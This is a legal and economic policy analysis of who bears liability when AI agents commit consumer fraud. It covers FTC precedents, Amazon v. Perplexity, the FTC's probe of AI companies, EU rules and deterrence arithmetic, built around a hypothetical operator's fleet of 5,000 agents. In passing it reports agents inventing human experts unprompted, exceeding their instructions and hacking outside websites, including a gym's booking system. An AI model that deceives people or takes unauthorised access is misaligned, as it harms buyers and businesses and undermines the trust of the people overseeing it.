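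The FTC won a roughly similar case against Neovi, which ran Qchex, a website where anyone could create a cheque and have it delivered by email or post. Fraudsters used it to draw cheques on other people's accounts. Over about six years, Neovi froze more than 13,000 accounts for fraud. Those accounts had drawn roughly 155,000 cheques worth more than $400 million. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), an appeals court held the company liable, even though its users had entered the false details and the service had lawful uses. Neovi had plenty of reason to believe that fraud was widespread, but kept creating and delivering cheques without properly checking who owned the accounts.

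The court treated Neovi's own conduct as an unfair practice and did not rely on the means and instrumentalities theory. The comparison between Neovi and an AI company is therefore stronger when the company is closer to the harmful act. A model provider that only returns text to an operator's server is fairly distant from it, but an agent developer that hosts the agents, provides their email addresses and sends their messages does much the same thing as Neovi did.

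The regulator's letter needs to be specific enough for the provider to act on. A useful letter identifies the accounts, quotes the false promise, attaches the finding that it was unlawful and describes features the provider can search for. A warning only that "some customers may be using AI to deceive people" gives the provider nothing to act on. A formal notice of penalty offenses can add civil penalties, but even an ordinary letter can establish knowledge.

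### Knowledge of a particular customer

Providers will object that knowing about a problem in general is different from knowing what one customer is doing, and the case law gives them considerable support. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), an appeals court held that eBay was not liable for counterfeit jewellery merely because it knew that some sellers offered fakes. To be liable, eBay had to know about particular listings or deliberately avoid learning about them, and it had removed those Tiffany reported.

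The Supreme Court went further in *Cox v. Sony* (2026). Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 100,000 notices about customers sharing music illegally, and Cox kept serving many of them. The Court held that serving known infringers did not make Cox liable for their infringement. To be liable, Cox would have had to intend the infringement, by encouraging it or offering a service tailored to it.

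*Cox* was a copyright case, and consumer protection law has its own precedents, in which courts have for decades accepted knowledge as a basis for liability. But Ferguson relied partly on copyright cases in his Rytr dissent, and an AI company could now ask a court to follow *Cox*. If courts did, a letter about a proven pattern would lose much of its legal force against a provider that neither encouraged the fraud nor built a product for it. This is probably the biggest legal risk to the strategy.

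Under English law, too, people who help to bring about another's wrong share liability for it only if they know the essential facts that make it wrongful, even if the main wrongdoer would be liable without that knowledge. The UK Supreme Court held this in *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024). A letter containing those facts would therefore be valuable evidence in Britain as well, although a provider would be liable only if it had also done more than supply a service that someone misused.

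### Tools with many lawful uses

Ferguson's point about lawful uses is a strong objection to an order like the one Rytr accepted, which took the review tool away from honest customers too. It is a much weaker objection to a demand that a provider stop serving a proven swindler, because other customers can still draft reviews, sell research reports and use the same model. The demand also raises fewer free-speech problems, because a court has already examined the swindler's false advertising.

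How far the remedy should extend depends on the product. If an operator told its agent to invent experts, the model provider might close the operator's account and search other accounts for the same instructions. If a developer's agents often invent experts without being asked, closing accounts will not be enough, because honest operators will have the same problem. The developer could have the software check any claim about qualifications before an agent sends it, or require the operator to enter the expert's name. Once a developer has repeatedly learned that its agents invent experts, it becomes harder to blame the customers.

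### The incentive not to look

Making providers liable for fraud they know about can also encourage them not to look for it. A provider that monitors its customers closely will find fraud and must then act on it, while a competitor that keeps no records can say it did not know. The invented operator spends about $7 per agent per month on computing, or $420,000 a year for its fleet, so a supplier that finds the fraud also loses a good customer. A company might respond by deleting logs sooner, or by designing its service so that it cannot read what customers send. Both can be good for privacy, so it is difficult to tell whether a company is protecting its customers or avoiding liability.

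The "reason to know" standard reduces this problem because it also covers companies that ignore obvious signs. A specific letter reduces it further, since the recipient can hardly claim not to know what it contains. But neither helps much with a fraud that no regulator has found yet. For those cases, the law has to make it safe for companies to look for fraud themselves.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, companies that host other people's content are generally not liable for illegal content they don't know about, but they lose that protection if they learn of it and fail to act promptly. Searching for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith does not by itself remove the protection. It is uncertain whether a company that runs AI agents counts as a host, because its own software helps write the agents' messages. A similar rule for AI providers could protect those that search for illegal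 activity, act on what they find and keep records of both.

A provider that risks a lawsuit by keeping a customer, but risks nothing by dropping one, will drop too many. An honest agent that brings in $7 a month is not worth even 15 minutes of a reviewer's time. Any duty to act on a letter should therefore require the provider to tell the customer why it acted and to have a person hear any appeal, at least when the letter describes a pattern and does not name that customer.

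### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon had also warned Perplexity before suing it, but the warnings did not settle the case. Perplexity provides a shopping agent, the Assistant, as part of its Comet browser. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch, and again afterwards, that it did not want the company's AI products in its store. The Assistant kept shopping there without identifying itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

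Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. Its best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which an appeals court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it by letter to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the trial judge relied on that case on March 9, 2026, when she barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected.

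That order was put on hold during the appeal, and on August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw it out. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, based the ruling on how the product works. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads the Amazon page. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity therefore probably does not.

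The judges also worried about users. If Perplexity were hacking Amazon, its customers might be guilty of helping, and the court doubted that Congress meant to criminalize using software to buy things. It stressed that the ruling covered only "access" under the hacking laws, on the facts before it. Perplexity could still be liable in other ways, such as under tort law, and Amazon can still enforce its terms of service.

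Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the decision as giving AI developers some protection. That protection seems narrower for agents that run without a user's browser. If a developer hosts 5,000 agents on its own servers and they log in to other companies' websites, the developer's computers contact those websites directly. The court expressly left open whether a provider with more control over an agent might be the one gaining access.

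The ruling widens a gap in hacking law. Amazon's customers wanted the Assistant to enter Amazon's store, but the man whose assistant hacked a gym's booking system may have lacked the intent that the US Act requires. If an American court also found that he, not the provider, had accessed the system, possibly nobody would have committed the offence.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon then changed its approach with an amended complaint on September 21, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according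 to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. If Amazon can prove that, the factual basis of the August ruling could change. Amazon also began blocking Muse, an agent made by Meta, telling customers that unauthorised AI agents violate the terms they had accepted.

Contract law is useful to a large shop that can make every customer accept its terms, but it is of little use to the small businesses that receive the invented operator's emails, because they have no contract with the AI provider.

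### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

The FTC can also pursue a provider for its own conduct, regardless of what a customer did. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that AI companies had recently disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions and hacking outside websites. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry began earlier in the year and also covers METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

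In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each was 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), and the FTC plans to send demands to more organisations. It has not announced any charges.

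The request for marketing material suggests one possible theory of liability. If a provider advertises that its agents will not deceive people, and its own tests show that they often do, the advertisement may be deceptive. The FTC would then not need a dishonest customer or the means-and-instrumentalities doctrine to bring a case. In 2024, Ferguson supported a case of this type against DoNotPay, which had exaggerated what its AI legal service could do.

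The documents could also matter for customers' misuse. Internal incident reports show what a provider knew and when, which is hard to prove from outside. They might also show that a provider found a pattern of misuse and acted quickly, which would be a good defence. However, the inquiry could make companies more reluctant to record or publish what goes wrong. Anthropic has told investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny, and companies will see candour as even riskier if they believe that the FTC chooses its targets for political reasons.

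### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. Typically, the company that made the model, the agent developer and the operator each have different duties. But someone who builds an agent from an open-source framework and starts using it under their own name can be both its provider and its deployer. Such an operator cannot avoid a provider's duties by blaming the company that made the model.

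The AI Act is mainly a safety law, and few of its duties address ordinary fraud.

| EU rule | Applies from | What it offers against agents that sell fake reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on certain manipulative or deceptive techniques | February 2025 | Only helps if the harm is significant |
| AI Act: duties on providers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Documentation and, for the most capable models, management of large-scale risks |
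| AI Act: telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2026 | The agent developer must build in disclosure unless it is obvious |
| AI Act: duties for high-risk systems | December 2027 for most, August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Nothing, because ordinary selling is not high-risk |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | Nothing for a buyer who only lost money |

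The EU had set August 2026 as the main date for high-risk systems but postponed it in 2026, partly because the technical standards companies were meant to follow were not ready.

The disclosure duty is the most useful of these for agents that email strangers. An agent that writes to a journalist as "Anna, a freelance researcher" would probably violate the duty, and a regulator would not have to prove that Anna's research was bad. But an agent that discloses that it is software can still lie about a human expert.

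Enforcement capacity is limited. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and can seek fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It says it has more than 125 staff, who also write guidance and promote European AI. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, but many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them. The 2026 amendments move some of that work to the AI Office when the same company makes both the model and the system built on it. An agent built on another company's model generally remains under national supervision.

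The revised Product Liability Directive gives injured people a more direct claim by treating software, including AI systems, as a product and making the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If a case is technically very complex, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business.

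The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not property or data used only for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim. If a defective agent deletes someone's family photographs, they can recover the cost of restoring them. If an agent takes $20 from a small business for a worthless report, the business can't recover the money under the directive, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial.

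The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped more. It covered fault-based claims for any type of loss that national law recognises, potentially including financial loss. In some cases, courts could have presumed that the defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A cheated buyer therefore has to rely on national law, which differs across the 27 member states, and would rarely sue over $20 in any of them.

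### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists look for the liability rule that minimizes the total cost of harm and precautions. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. American negligence law has a related test, the Hand formula, named after Judge Learned Hand. A precaution is worth taking if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is its cost, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss.

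The invented operator's 10,000 monthly sales at $20 cost buyers $200,000 a month, assuming the reports are worthless. Suppose a model provider could stop half of these sales with a search that costs $5,000 a month. The search would save buyers $100,000, but it could also cut off honest customers by mistake. If 200 honest customers are cut off and each loses $300, the total cost is $65,000, which is less than the search saves. With 500 such mistakes, the total rises to $155,000, and the search does more harm than good.

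The operator can usually prevent this fraud at even lower cost, because the operator can choose not to commit it. Liability should deter the operator, but it works only if the operator has something to lose. The scheme earns $1.8 million a year and costs buyers $2.4 million. An operator who was sure to pay for all of that damage would not start. But if the operator has hidden or spent most of the money and a court can reach only $100,000, the operator still gains $1.7 million. Raising the penalty to $10 million would not reduce that gain. Economists call such a defendant "judgment-proof", and Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that people who cannot pay for the harm they cause take too little care.

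The best economic argument for also making the provider liable is that it can pay and can pass the cost on to its customers. If 0.5% of its agents were abusive and each cost buyers $40 a month, compensating every buyer would cost an average of 20 cents per agent per month, or about 3% of a $7 computing bill. The provider can afford this for small frauds, but it may be unable to pay when one agent causes a loss of many millions of dollars.

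Spreading the cost evenly makes honest customers pay for dishonest ones. A refundable deposit would be better targeted. At $50 per agent, the hypothetical operator would have to deposit $250,000, equal to the fleet's first seven weeks of profit, and would lose it if a court found fraud. An honest hobbyist with one agent would get the $50 back. Compulsory insurance could work similarly, provided insurers can tell careful operators from careless ones.

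Noam Kolt, whose work applies the economics of principals and agents to AI, would likewise allocate liability according to who is best placed to prevent a harm, rather than always placing it on the user or the developer. For the invented operator, liability would then depend on the type of failure. The operator can most easily notice a false promise in its own emails. An agent developer can most easily fix software that keeps inventing experts, and a model provider may be the only company that sees the same instructions arriving from many accounts. The weakness is that nobody knows for certain who was best placed to prevent the harm until a court has examined the facts, so companies and their insurers will find it hard to plan.

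A letter about a proven pattern removes some of that uncertainty because it lowers the model provider's cost of finding the fraud. Without the letter, the provider would have to search millions of requests for any kind of fraud. With it, the provider can search for one promise that a court has found to be false, and the regulator has already covered the cost of proving it. This gives a good economic case for expecting the provider to act. If the operator runs an open-weight model on a private machine, however, the payment processor may be able to stop the fraud at the lowest cost.

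## Turning one proven case into many

A judgment against the invented operator would shut down its 5,000 agents but bind nobody else. If 100 other operators also sold reports with a false promise of a human expert, no regulator would have the resources to litigate every case from scratch. A single case can take years. The FTC sued Corpay, which sells fuel cards to businesses, in December 2019, and an appeals court largely upheld the agency's victory only in January 2026, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026).

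Regulators can make later cases cheaper in several ways.

| Instrument | What the regulator needs first | Time | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of penalty offenses (FTC) | A contested FTC order against somebody | Years for the order, days for the mailing | Recipients who know of the ruling |
| Trade rule (FTC) | Evidence that the practice is widespread | About two years for fake reviews, almost six on average | Every seller the FTC regulates |
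| New reading of an old law (FCC) | A law whose words already fit | About three months for AI voices | Everyone the old law covers |
| Sweep (SEC) | A simple violation and a list of firms | Months per round | Firms on the list |
| Direct fine (CMA) | Its own investigation | No court case before the fine | One firm at a time |
| Private lawsuits | A law that sets damages | Whenever victims sue | Defendants with an address and money |

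### Penalty notices

A company that deceives customers for the first time ordinarily pays the FTC no civil penalty. The FTC can change that by sending the company a notice of penalty offenses, which lists practices the FTC has already ruled unlawful. A recipient that continues those practices risks a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, the maximum since January 2025. The FTC must prove that it had condemned the conduct in an earlier written decision and that the company knew the conduct was unlawful.

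Only a contested order from the FTC's in-house proceedings counts as such a decision. Settlements and federal court judgments do not count, so if the FTC took the invented operator to federal court and won, it could not base a penalty notice on the judgment.

Before 2021 the FTC had used this power only once this century, according to Venable's *FTC's Notice of Penalty Offenses* (2021). In October of that year it sent notices to 70 for-profit colleges, about 700 companies that use endorsements, and more than 1,100 businesses that pitch ways to make money. In January 2023 WealthPress, which sold investment advice, became the first recipient of the money-making notice to pay a penalty. It agreed to pay $500,000 and refund more than $1.2 million, the FTC announced. The FTC later sent notices to almost 700 more companies and then issued its first notice on privacy, according to JD Supra.

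The many letters have led to few penalties. They may still have prompted some companies to quietly change their advertising, but nobody has measured that. Greenberg (2023) argues that notices are also fairer than surprising a company with a novel lawsuit, because the recipient learns in advance what the FTC considers unlawful.

A recipient that contests the case has good defences. It can demand a new trial of the facts, including whether its conduct resembles the conduct in the earlier case, and can ask the court to review the FTC's original legal conclusion. Kelley Drye's *Flexing the Agency's Muscles* cites the case against Hopkins Dodge, a car dealer, which the government lost because the FTC's findings in the earlier proceeding were not specific enough. The FTC must also offer penalty cases to the Justice Department before bringing them itself.

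The old rulings the FTC relies on may not fit new facts. The 12 decisions behind the money-making notice date from 1941 to 1980, and one concerned a company in the mushroom business. In an earlier round of letters, the FTC warned 78 retailers against selling rayon as bamboo. It relied on textile cases that did not involve bamboo, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law's *FTC Notice of Penalty Offense Letters* (2021). Amazon, Macy's and Walmart were among the retailers that later settled, so no court decided whether the old cases were similar enough to apply. Kelley Drye's *The Un-Sprung Bear Trap* asks how the FTC can generalise from the facts of one case to a whole practice.

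For AI agents, the closest existing notice is probably the one on endorsements, which covers false claims about people who recommend a product. But an operator would argue that an expert who supposedly checks a report is part of the service and does not endorse anything.

The FTC would also need somewhere to send the letter. The recipients in 2021 had offices and lawyers, but an operator may be known only by 5,000 invented names. If the FTC emailed the notice to every agent and no person read it, it would be hard to prove that the operator knew about the ruling. Notices are therefore most useful against agent developers and established companies that use agents. They are useful against individual operators only after investigators have found them.

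### The Intuit ruling

The FTC may no longer be able to issue the contested orders it needs for new notices. In March 2022 it began an in-house case against Intuit over advertisements for "free" TurboTax software, which most taxpayers could not use without paying. The commissioners issued a 20-year order in January 2024. On March 20, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out the order. The court reasoned in *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (Jones, 2026) that a deceptive advertising claim is close to the common-law claims of fraud and deceit, and that the Constitution therefore reserves it for the federal courts.

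Covington's *Fifth Circuit Holds That the FTC Cannot Use Administrative Adjudication* (2026) describes the ruling as narrow because it covers only deceptive advertising and binds only that circuit. But a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business. Intuit is based in California and still brought its challenge in the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas. An operator whose agents email businesses all over the country could also file there.

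Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts that the FTC will send more notices based on its older orders, and perhaps charge companies with unfairness, which has no obvious equivalent in the common law. The older orders help with frauds proved decades ago. For a new pattern, the FTC would have to spend several years on an in-house case that a court might then overturn. Few such cases reach the end anyway. In June 2026, the FTC listed only one appeals court challenge to its cease-and-desist orders, which was Intuit's.

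### Trade rules

A trade rule bans a named practice for every seller the FTC regulates. The FTC can then sue violators without first sending anyone a letter. It can seek refunds, and also penalties if the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unlawful. Earlier cases help justify a rule because the FTC can propose one only if it has reason to believe the practice is widespread, and past orders count as evidence of that.

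The FTC took just under two years to make its rule on fake reviews. It announced the idea in November 2022, published a draft in July 2023, held a hearing in February 2024 and finished the rule that August, according to Keller and Heckman's *FTC Finalizes Rule Against Fake Reviews and Testimonials*. The rule took effect in October. This was fast for a rule subject to the extra steps that Congress imposed in 1975 and 1980, which Lubbers (2016) criticises in *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*. Kelley Drye's *The FTC's Magnuson-Moss Rulemaking Process* reports that, by Lubbers's count, rules subject to those steps took almost six years on average, compared with less than one year for rules the FTC made by the ordinary procedure.

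The rule covers most of the practices in this kind of fraud: reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product, payment for positive reviews, undisclosed reviews by insiders, supposedly independent review sites that the seller controls, suppression of bad reviews, and fake followers or views. It clearly applies to an operator whose agents post praise under invented names.

By late December 2025, 14 months after the rule took effect, the FTC had alleged a violation in only one case, against Growth Cave, according to DLA Piper (2025). It also sent warning letters to ten companies that month, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Issues Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026). In April 2026 it announced a settlement with TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly make children taller. The FTC alleged that TruHeight's employees had written fake reviews and that bots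 with fake profiles had posted comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. In May the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a purported home repair business that allegedly had no technicians and many five-star reviews, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. Minnesota filed its own lawsuit at the same time.

Mintz's *Show Me The Money* (2026) concludes that TruHeight's conduct around reviews justified the large penalty because a rule covered that conduct, even though misleading parents about their children's growth seems worse than faking comments on Instagram.

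No rule covers a false promise that a human expert has checked a report. A new rule would have to satisfy Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026), he opposed sweeping rules but supported narrow ones based on strong evidence. A ban on falsely claiming human review would be narrow enough. The evidence would have to come from several cases against operators, who might have switched to a different false claim by the time the FTC issued the rule.

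### Reading an old law to cover a new technique

Sometimes a regulator can apply an existing law instead of writing a new rule. On February 8, 2024, 18 days after the fake-Biden calls, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That Act already required callers to get consent before most calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice, so the ruling took effect at once. The process took about three months, starting with the FCC's request for comments on AI calls in November 2023.

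The FCC's ruling applies even to callers who don't know about it, and it gave state attorneys general and private plaintiffs a clearer basis for suing. But in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act in civil cases. A judge would probably agree with the FCC anyway, because a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, but could easily reject a more inventive reading of an old law.

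Email law offers a similar opportunity. The CAN-SPAM Act applies to whoever "initiates" a commercial email, but exempts companies that merely relay messages automatically to recipients whom another person has chosen. On a platform such as iLands, the agents choose the recipients, so it is uncertain whether the company that hosts them is relaying other people's messages or initiating its own. Congress gave the FTC ordinary rulemaking power under this Act, so the FTC could answer the question without the slow procedure it needs for other trade rules, though a court could still disagree.

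### Sweeps

In a sweep, a regulator looks for the same violation at many firms and settles with them on similar terms. The SEC's largest recent sweep targeted financial firms that had failed to keep business messages their employees sent on WhatsApp and in personal texts, which brokers are required to preserve. In December 2021 a JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. The SEC then had other firms check the phones of a sample of their staff, and in September 2022 it announced settlements with 16 firms totaling $1.1 billion. By late 2024 it had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties.

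The first case gave the SEC a template for the rest. The SEC had to show only that messages were missing, not that anyone had lost money. The firms also had strong reasons to settle because they were registered, solvent and anxious to keep their licences.

Critics objected that firms were paying enormous sums even though the SEC had not identified harmed investors. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, urged the agency in 2024 to reconsider its approach. Cases built from a template take so little work to bring that a regulator may pursue an easy violation instead of a more harmful one.

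The FTC has tried something smaller with AI, announcing its case against Rytr together with four others. Three of those four accused sellers of falsely promising income from online stores that AI would run. European consumer authorities use sweeps mainly to check websites. In a sweep of reviews on 223 large sites, with results published in 2022, they could not confirm that 144 of the sites did enough to ensure the reviews were genuine.

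A sweep would work badly against anonymous operators, because there is no list of them, but better against companies that host agents. A regulator could ask each host for a random sample of 1,000 outgoing sales emails and check whether they contain a working opt-out and a postal address. That would catch careless hosts quickly, though it would miss emails that include both but lie about an expert.

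### Direct fines in the United Kingdom

Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a firm has broken consumer law, instead of having to persuade a court. It can fine the firm up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and order it to compensate customers. In November 2025 it opened its first eight investigations under the new power, all into online pricing practices, and wrote to 100 other firms advising them to check their own. Unlike the FTC's penalty notices, those letters did not require an earlier ruling, but they also did not raise the maximum fine for firms that ignored them.

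A firm can appeal to a court, so a determined defendant can still slow the case down. The power also covers only consumer law, and the invented operator sells to businesses. If it sold to consumers, its turnover of $2.4 million would mean a maximum fine of £300,000 (roughly $400,000), which is less than three months' profit. An order to compensate every customer could cost it more than the fine.

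### Private lawsuits

Private lawsuits cost the regulator nothing. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act lets the recipient of an unlawful call sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. The recipient does not have to prove a loss, and lawyers can combine thousands of calls in one class action. If the invented operator's agents made 10,000 unlawful AI-voice calls, the operator would owe at least $5 million.

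These sums attracted lawyers. In a 2015 dissent, FCC commissioner Ajit Pai wrote that lawsuits under the Act had risen from 14 in 2008 to 1,908 in the first nine months of 2014. The US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute later counted 3,121 such lawsuits in the 17 months from August 2015.

Pai complained that lawyers found it more profitable to sue legitimate American businesses than scammers and foreign fraudsters. One of his examples was a lawsuit against the Los Angeles Lakers basketball team over a text confirming that it had received a fan's message. The Chamber has an interest in this argument because it represents businesses that get sued. But the incentive is real, because a lawyer who works for a share of the damages will choose to sue a careless company that can pay rather than a swindler who has hidden the money.

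Under the CAN-SPAM Act, only regulators, state attorneys general and internet access providers harmed by the spam can sue. Jeff Sebo, who received about 40 iLands emails in a week, therefore has no claim under the Act, though 40 unlawful robocalls would have entitled him to at least $20,000. Providers can claim up to $100 for each message with false information about its origin and up to $25 for each other violation. Damages for these other violations are capped at $1 million, which a court can triple. In *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009), an appeals court rejected a lawsuit by a man who ran a small email service and collected spam in order to sue over it.

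States may still ban deceptive email, and some let recipients sue. Washington State's law provided for $500 per message when the state's highest court decided *Brown v. Old Navy* in 2025. The court held that the law covers any false or misleading subject line, such as one announcing the last day of a sale that then continues. Lawyers soon filed dozens of lawsuits, mostly against well-known retailers. A private right to sue over AI agents' emails would probably have the same effect, making honest companies supervise their agents more carefully but leaving most of the fraud to regulators.

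### The BOTS Act

Congress had already explicitly banned one of the main misuse patterns in the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of December 2016. The Act prohibits getting around the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits, and reselling tickets knowingly obtained this way. Violations carry the same penalties as breaking a trade rule. The FTC brought its first three cases in January 2021, against ticket brokers in New York, and then brought no more for over four years.

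In March 2025 the president ordered the FTC to enforce the Act rigorously. In August the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker. It alleges that the company used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy at least 379,776 tickets for nearly $57 million in about 14 months, and resold some of them for about $64 million. For one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six tickets per customer, the company allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets. The company denies using bots and argues that the Act does not apply to it.

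In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, alleging that the companies knew brokers were exceeding the limits and that both companies profited from resale fees. The FTC was litigating both cases in March 2026, according to Mufarrige.

The Act doesn't specify how a ticket-buying program has to work, so it would cover an AI agent that shops through 200 accounts just as it covers an older bot. It was long neglected partly because Ticketmaster had most of the evidence and, if the FTC is right, a financial reason to ignore it. Enforcement also had to compete with the FTC's other priorities until the White House intervened. The law's wording wasn't the cause, because it was the same in 2024, when there were no cases, as in 2025.

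### Refunds, staff and borders

The FTC has also lost its easiest way to recover money. Between 2016 and 2020, it obtained an estimated $11.2 billion in refunds through lawsuits under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, according to Mintz. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this section allows courts to stop a practice but not to order refunds.

The FTC can still seek refunds if the defendant has broken a rule or one of several specific laws. Otherwise it must first win an in-house order and then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Cooley notes that the Intuit ruling blocks this second route for deceptive advertising in the Fifth Circuit. In *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agency again asked Congress to restore its power to recover money.

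The CAN-SPAM Act could partly fill the gap in the invented operator's case, because Congress treats a violation of it like a violation of a trade rule. If the agents' emails had false sender details or no way to opt out, the FTC could seek penalties without a notice. Refunds would be harder to justify, since the buyers lost money because of the imaginary expert, not a missing unsubscribe link. State attorneys general often have broader powers, and a joint case with them can recover money that the FTC could not obtain alone.

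Staff numbers limit all of this. On June 30, 2026, the FTC listed 56 court cases seeking injunctions or refunds and 20 seeking penalties or enforcing orders, including competition cases. Its lawyers were also handling 51 cases, most of them attempts to block the agency's actions. Ferguson told Congress in 2025 he planned to cut the staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100.

An enforcer can also lose its first case, and other defendants can then cite the ruling. In May 2020, the FTC sued American Future Systems, a publisher it accused of deceptive sales, and lost on every claim after a trial. A judge later ordered the agency to pay some of the company's legal fees, and its appeal was still pending in June 2026.

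Robocalls show what persistent enforcement can achieve with these resources. The FTC has brought 175 actions against 575 companies and 449 individuals and collected nearly $400 million. Complaints about unwanted calls fell by more than 52% between 2021 and 2025. The FTC attributes much of the drop to its enforcement, but carriers also began signing calls and expanded traceback over the same period, and some people may have stopped complaining.

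The law is harder to enforce against operators abroad. A 2006 law lets the FTC share evidence with foreign agencies, but it will expire in September 2027 unless Congress renews it. Courts generally do not collect another country's civil penalties, although they may enforce an award of damages. In 2008, Facebook won an $873 million judgment under the CAN-SPAM Act against Adam Guerbuez, a spammer in Montreal. A Quebec court agreed to enforce the judgment, but Guerbuez filed for bankruptcy.

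### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a penalty deters a rational offender if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain. The hypothetical operator gains $1.8 million a year. If it has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $36 million ($1.8 million ÷ 0.05). At 40%, it must exceed $4.5 million.

One proven case can produce that change in the odds. Suppose the regulator has enough staff to bring five full cases a year against 100 similar operators, so each operator has a 5% chance of being caught. If the first judgment, a template complaint and a known way of finding the bank accounts cut the work per case to an eighth, the same staff can bring 40 cases, and the chance rises to 40%.

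On paper, American penalties are already high enough in both situations. At $53,088 per violation, 679 deceptive sales, which the operator makes in about two days, would justify a penalty of more than $36 million. A year's sales could in theory cost it $6.4 billion, but the authorities couldn't collect most of that if the operator is judgment-proof. The last column below assumes that they can collect $1 million.

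| Chance of being caught | Penalty needed to outweigh a $1.8 million gain | Average loss if only $1 million is within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $36 million | $50,000 |
| 10% | $18 million | $100,000 |
| 40% | $4.5 million | $400,000 |
| 100% | $1.8 million | $1 million |

A larger official fine would not change the last column, but raising the chance of being caught from 5% to 40% makes the average loss eight times as large. Even if the operator were certain to be caught, it would still have $800,000 left.

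Regulators often collect only a small part of the penalties they win. The three ticket brokers that the FTC sued in 2021 faced judgments of $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford more. TruHeight had to pay only $750,000 of its $4 million judgment for the same reason. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790.

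Freezing assets early can help more than a larger fine. In July 2025 the FTC sued seven companies and three people over an alleged debt-relief fraud and obtained a temporary restraining order the same day. The three people later agreed to hand over assets worth about $12.8 million, and in April 2026 the FTC was seeking another $6.2 million from the companies' frozen accounts. The FTC had accused the defendants of breaking several trade rules, which gave it a legal basis for claiming the money. It would need a similar basis before it could ask for a freeze against the invented operator.

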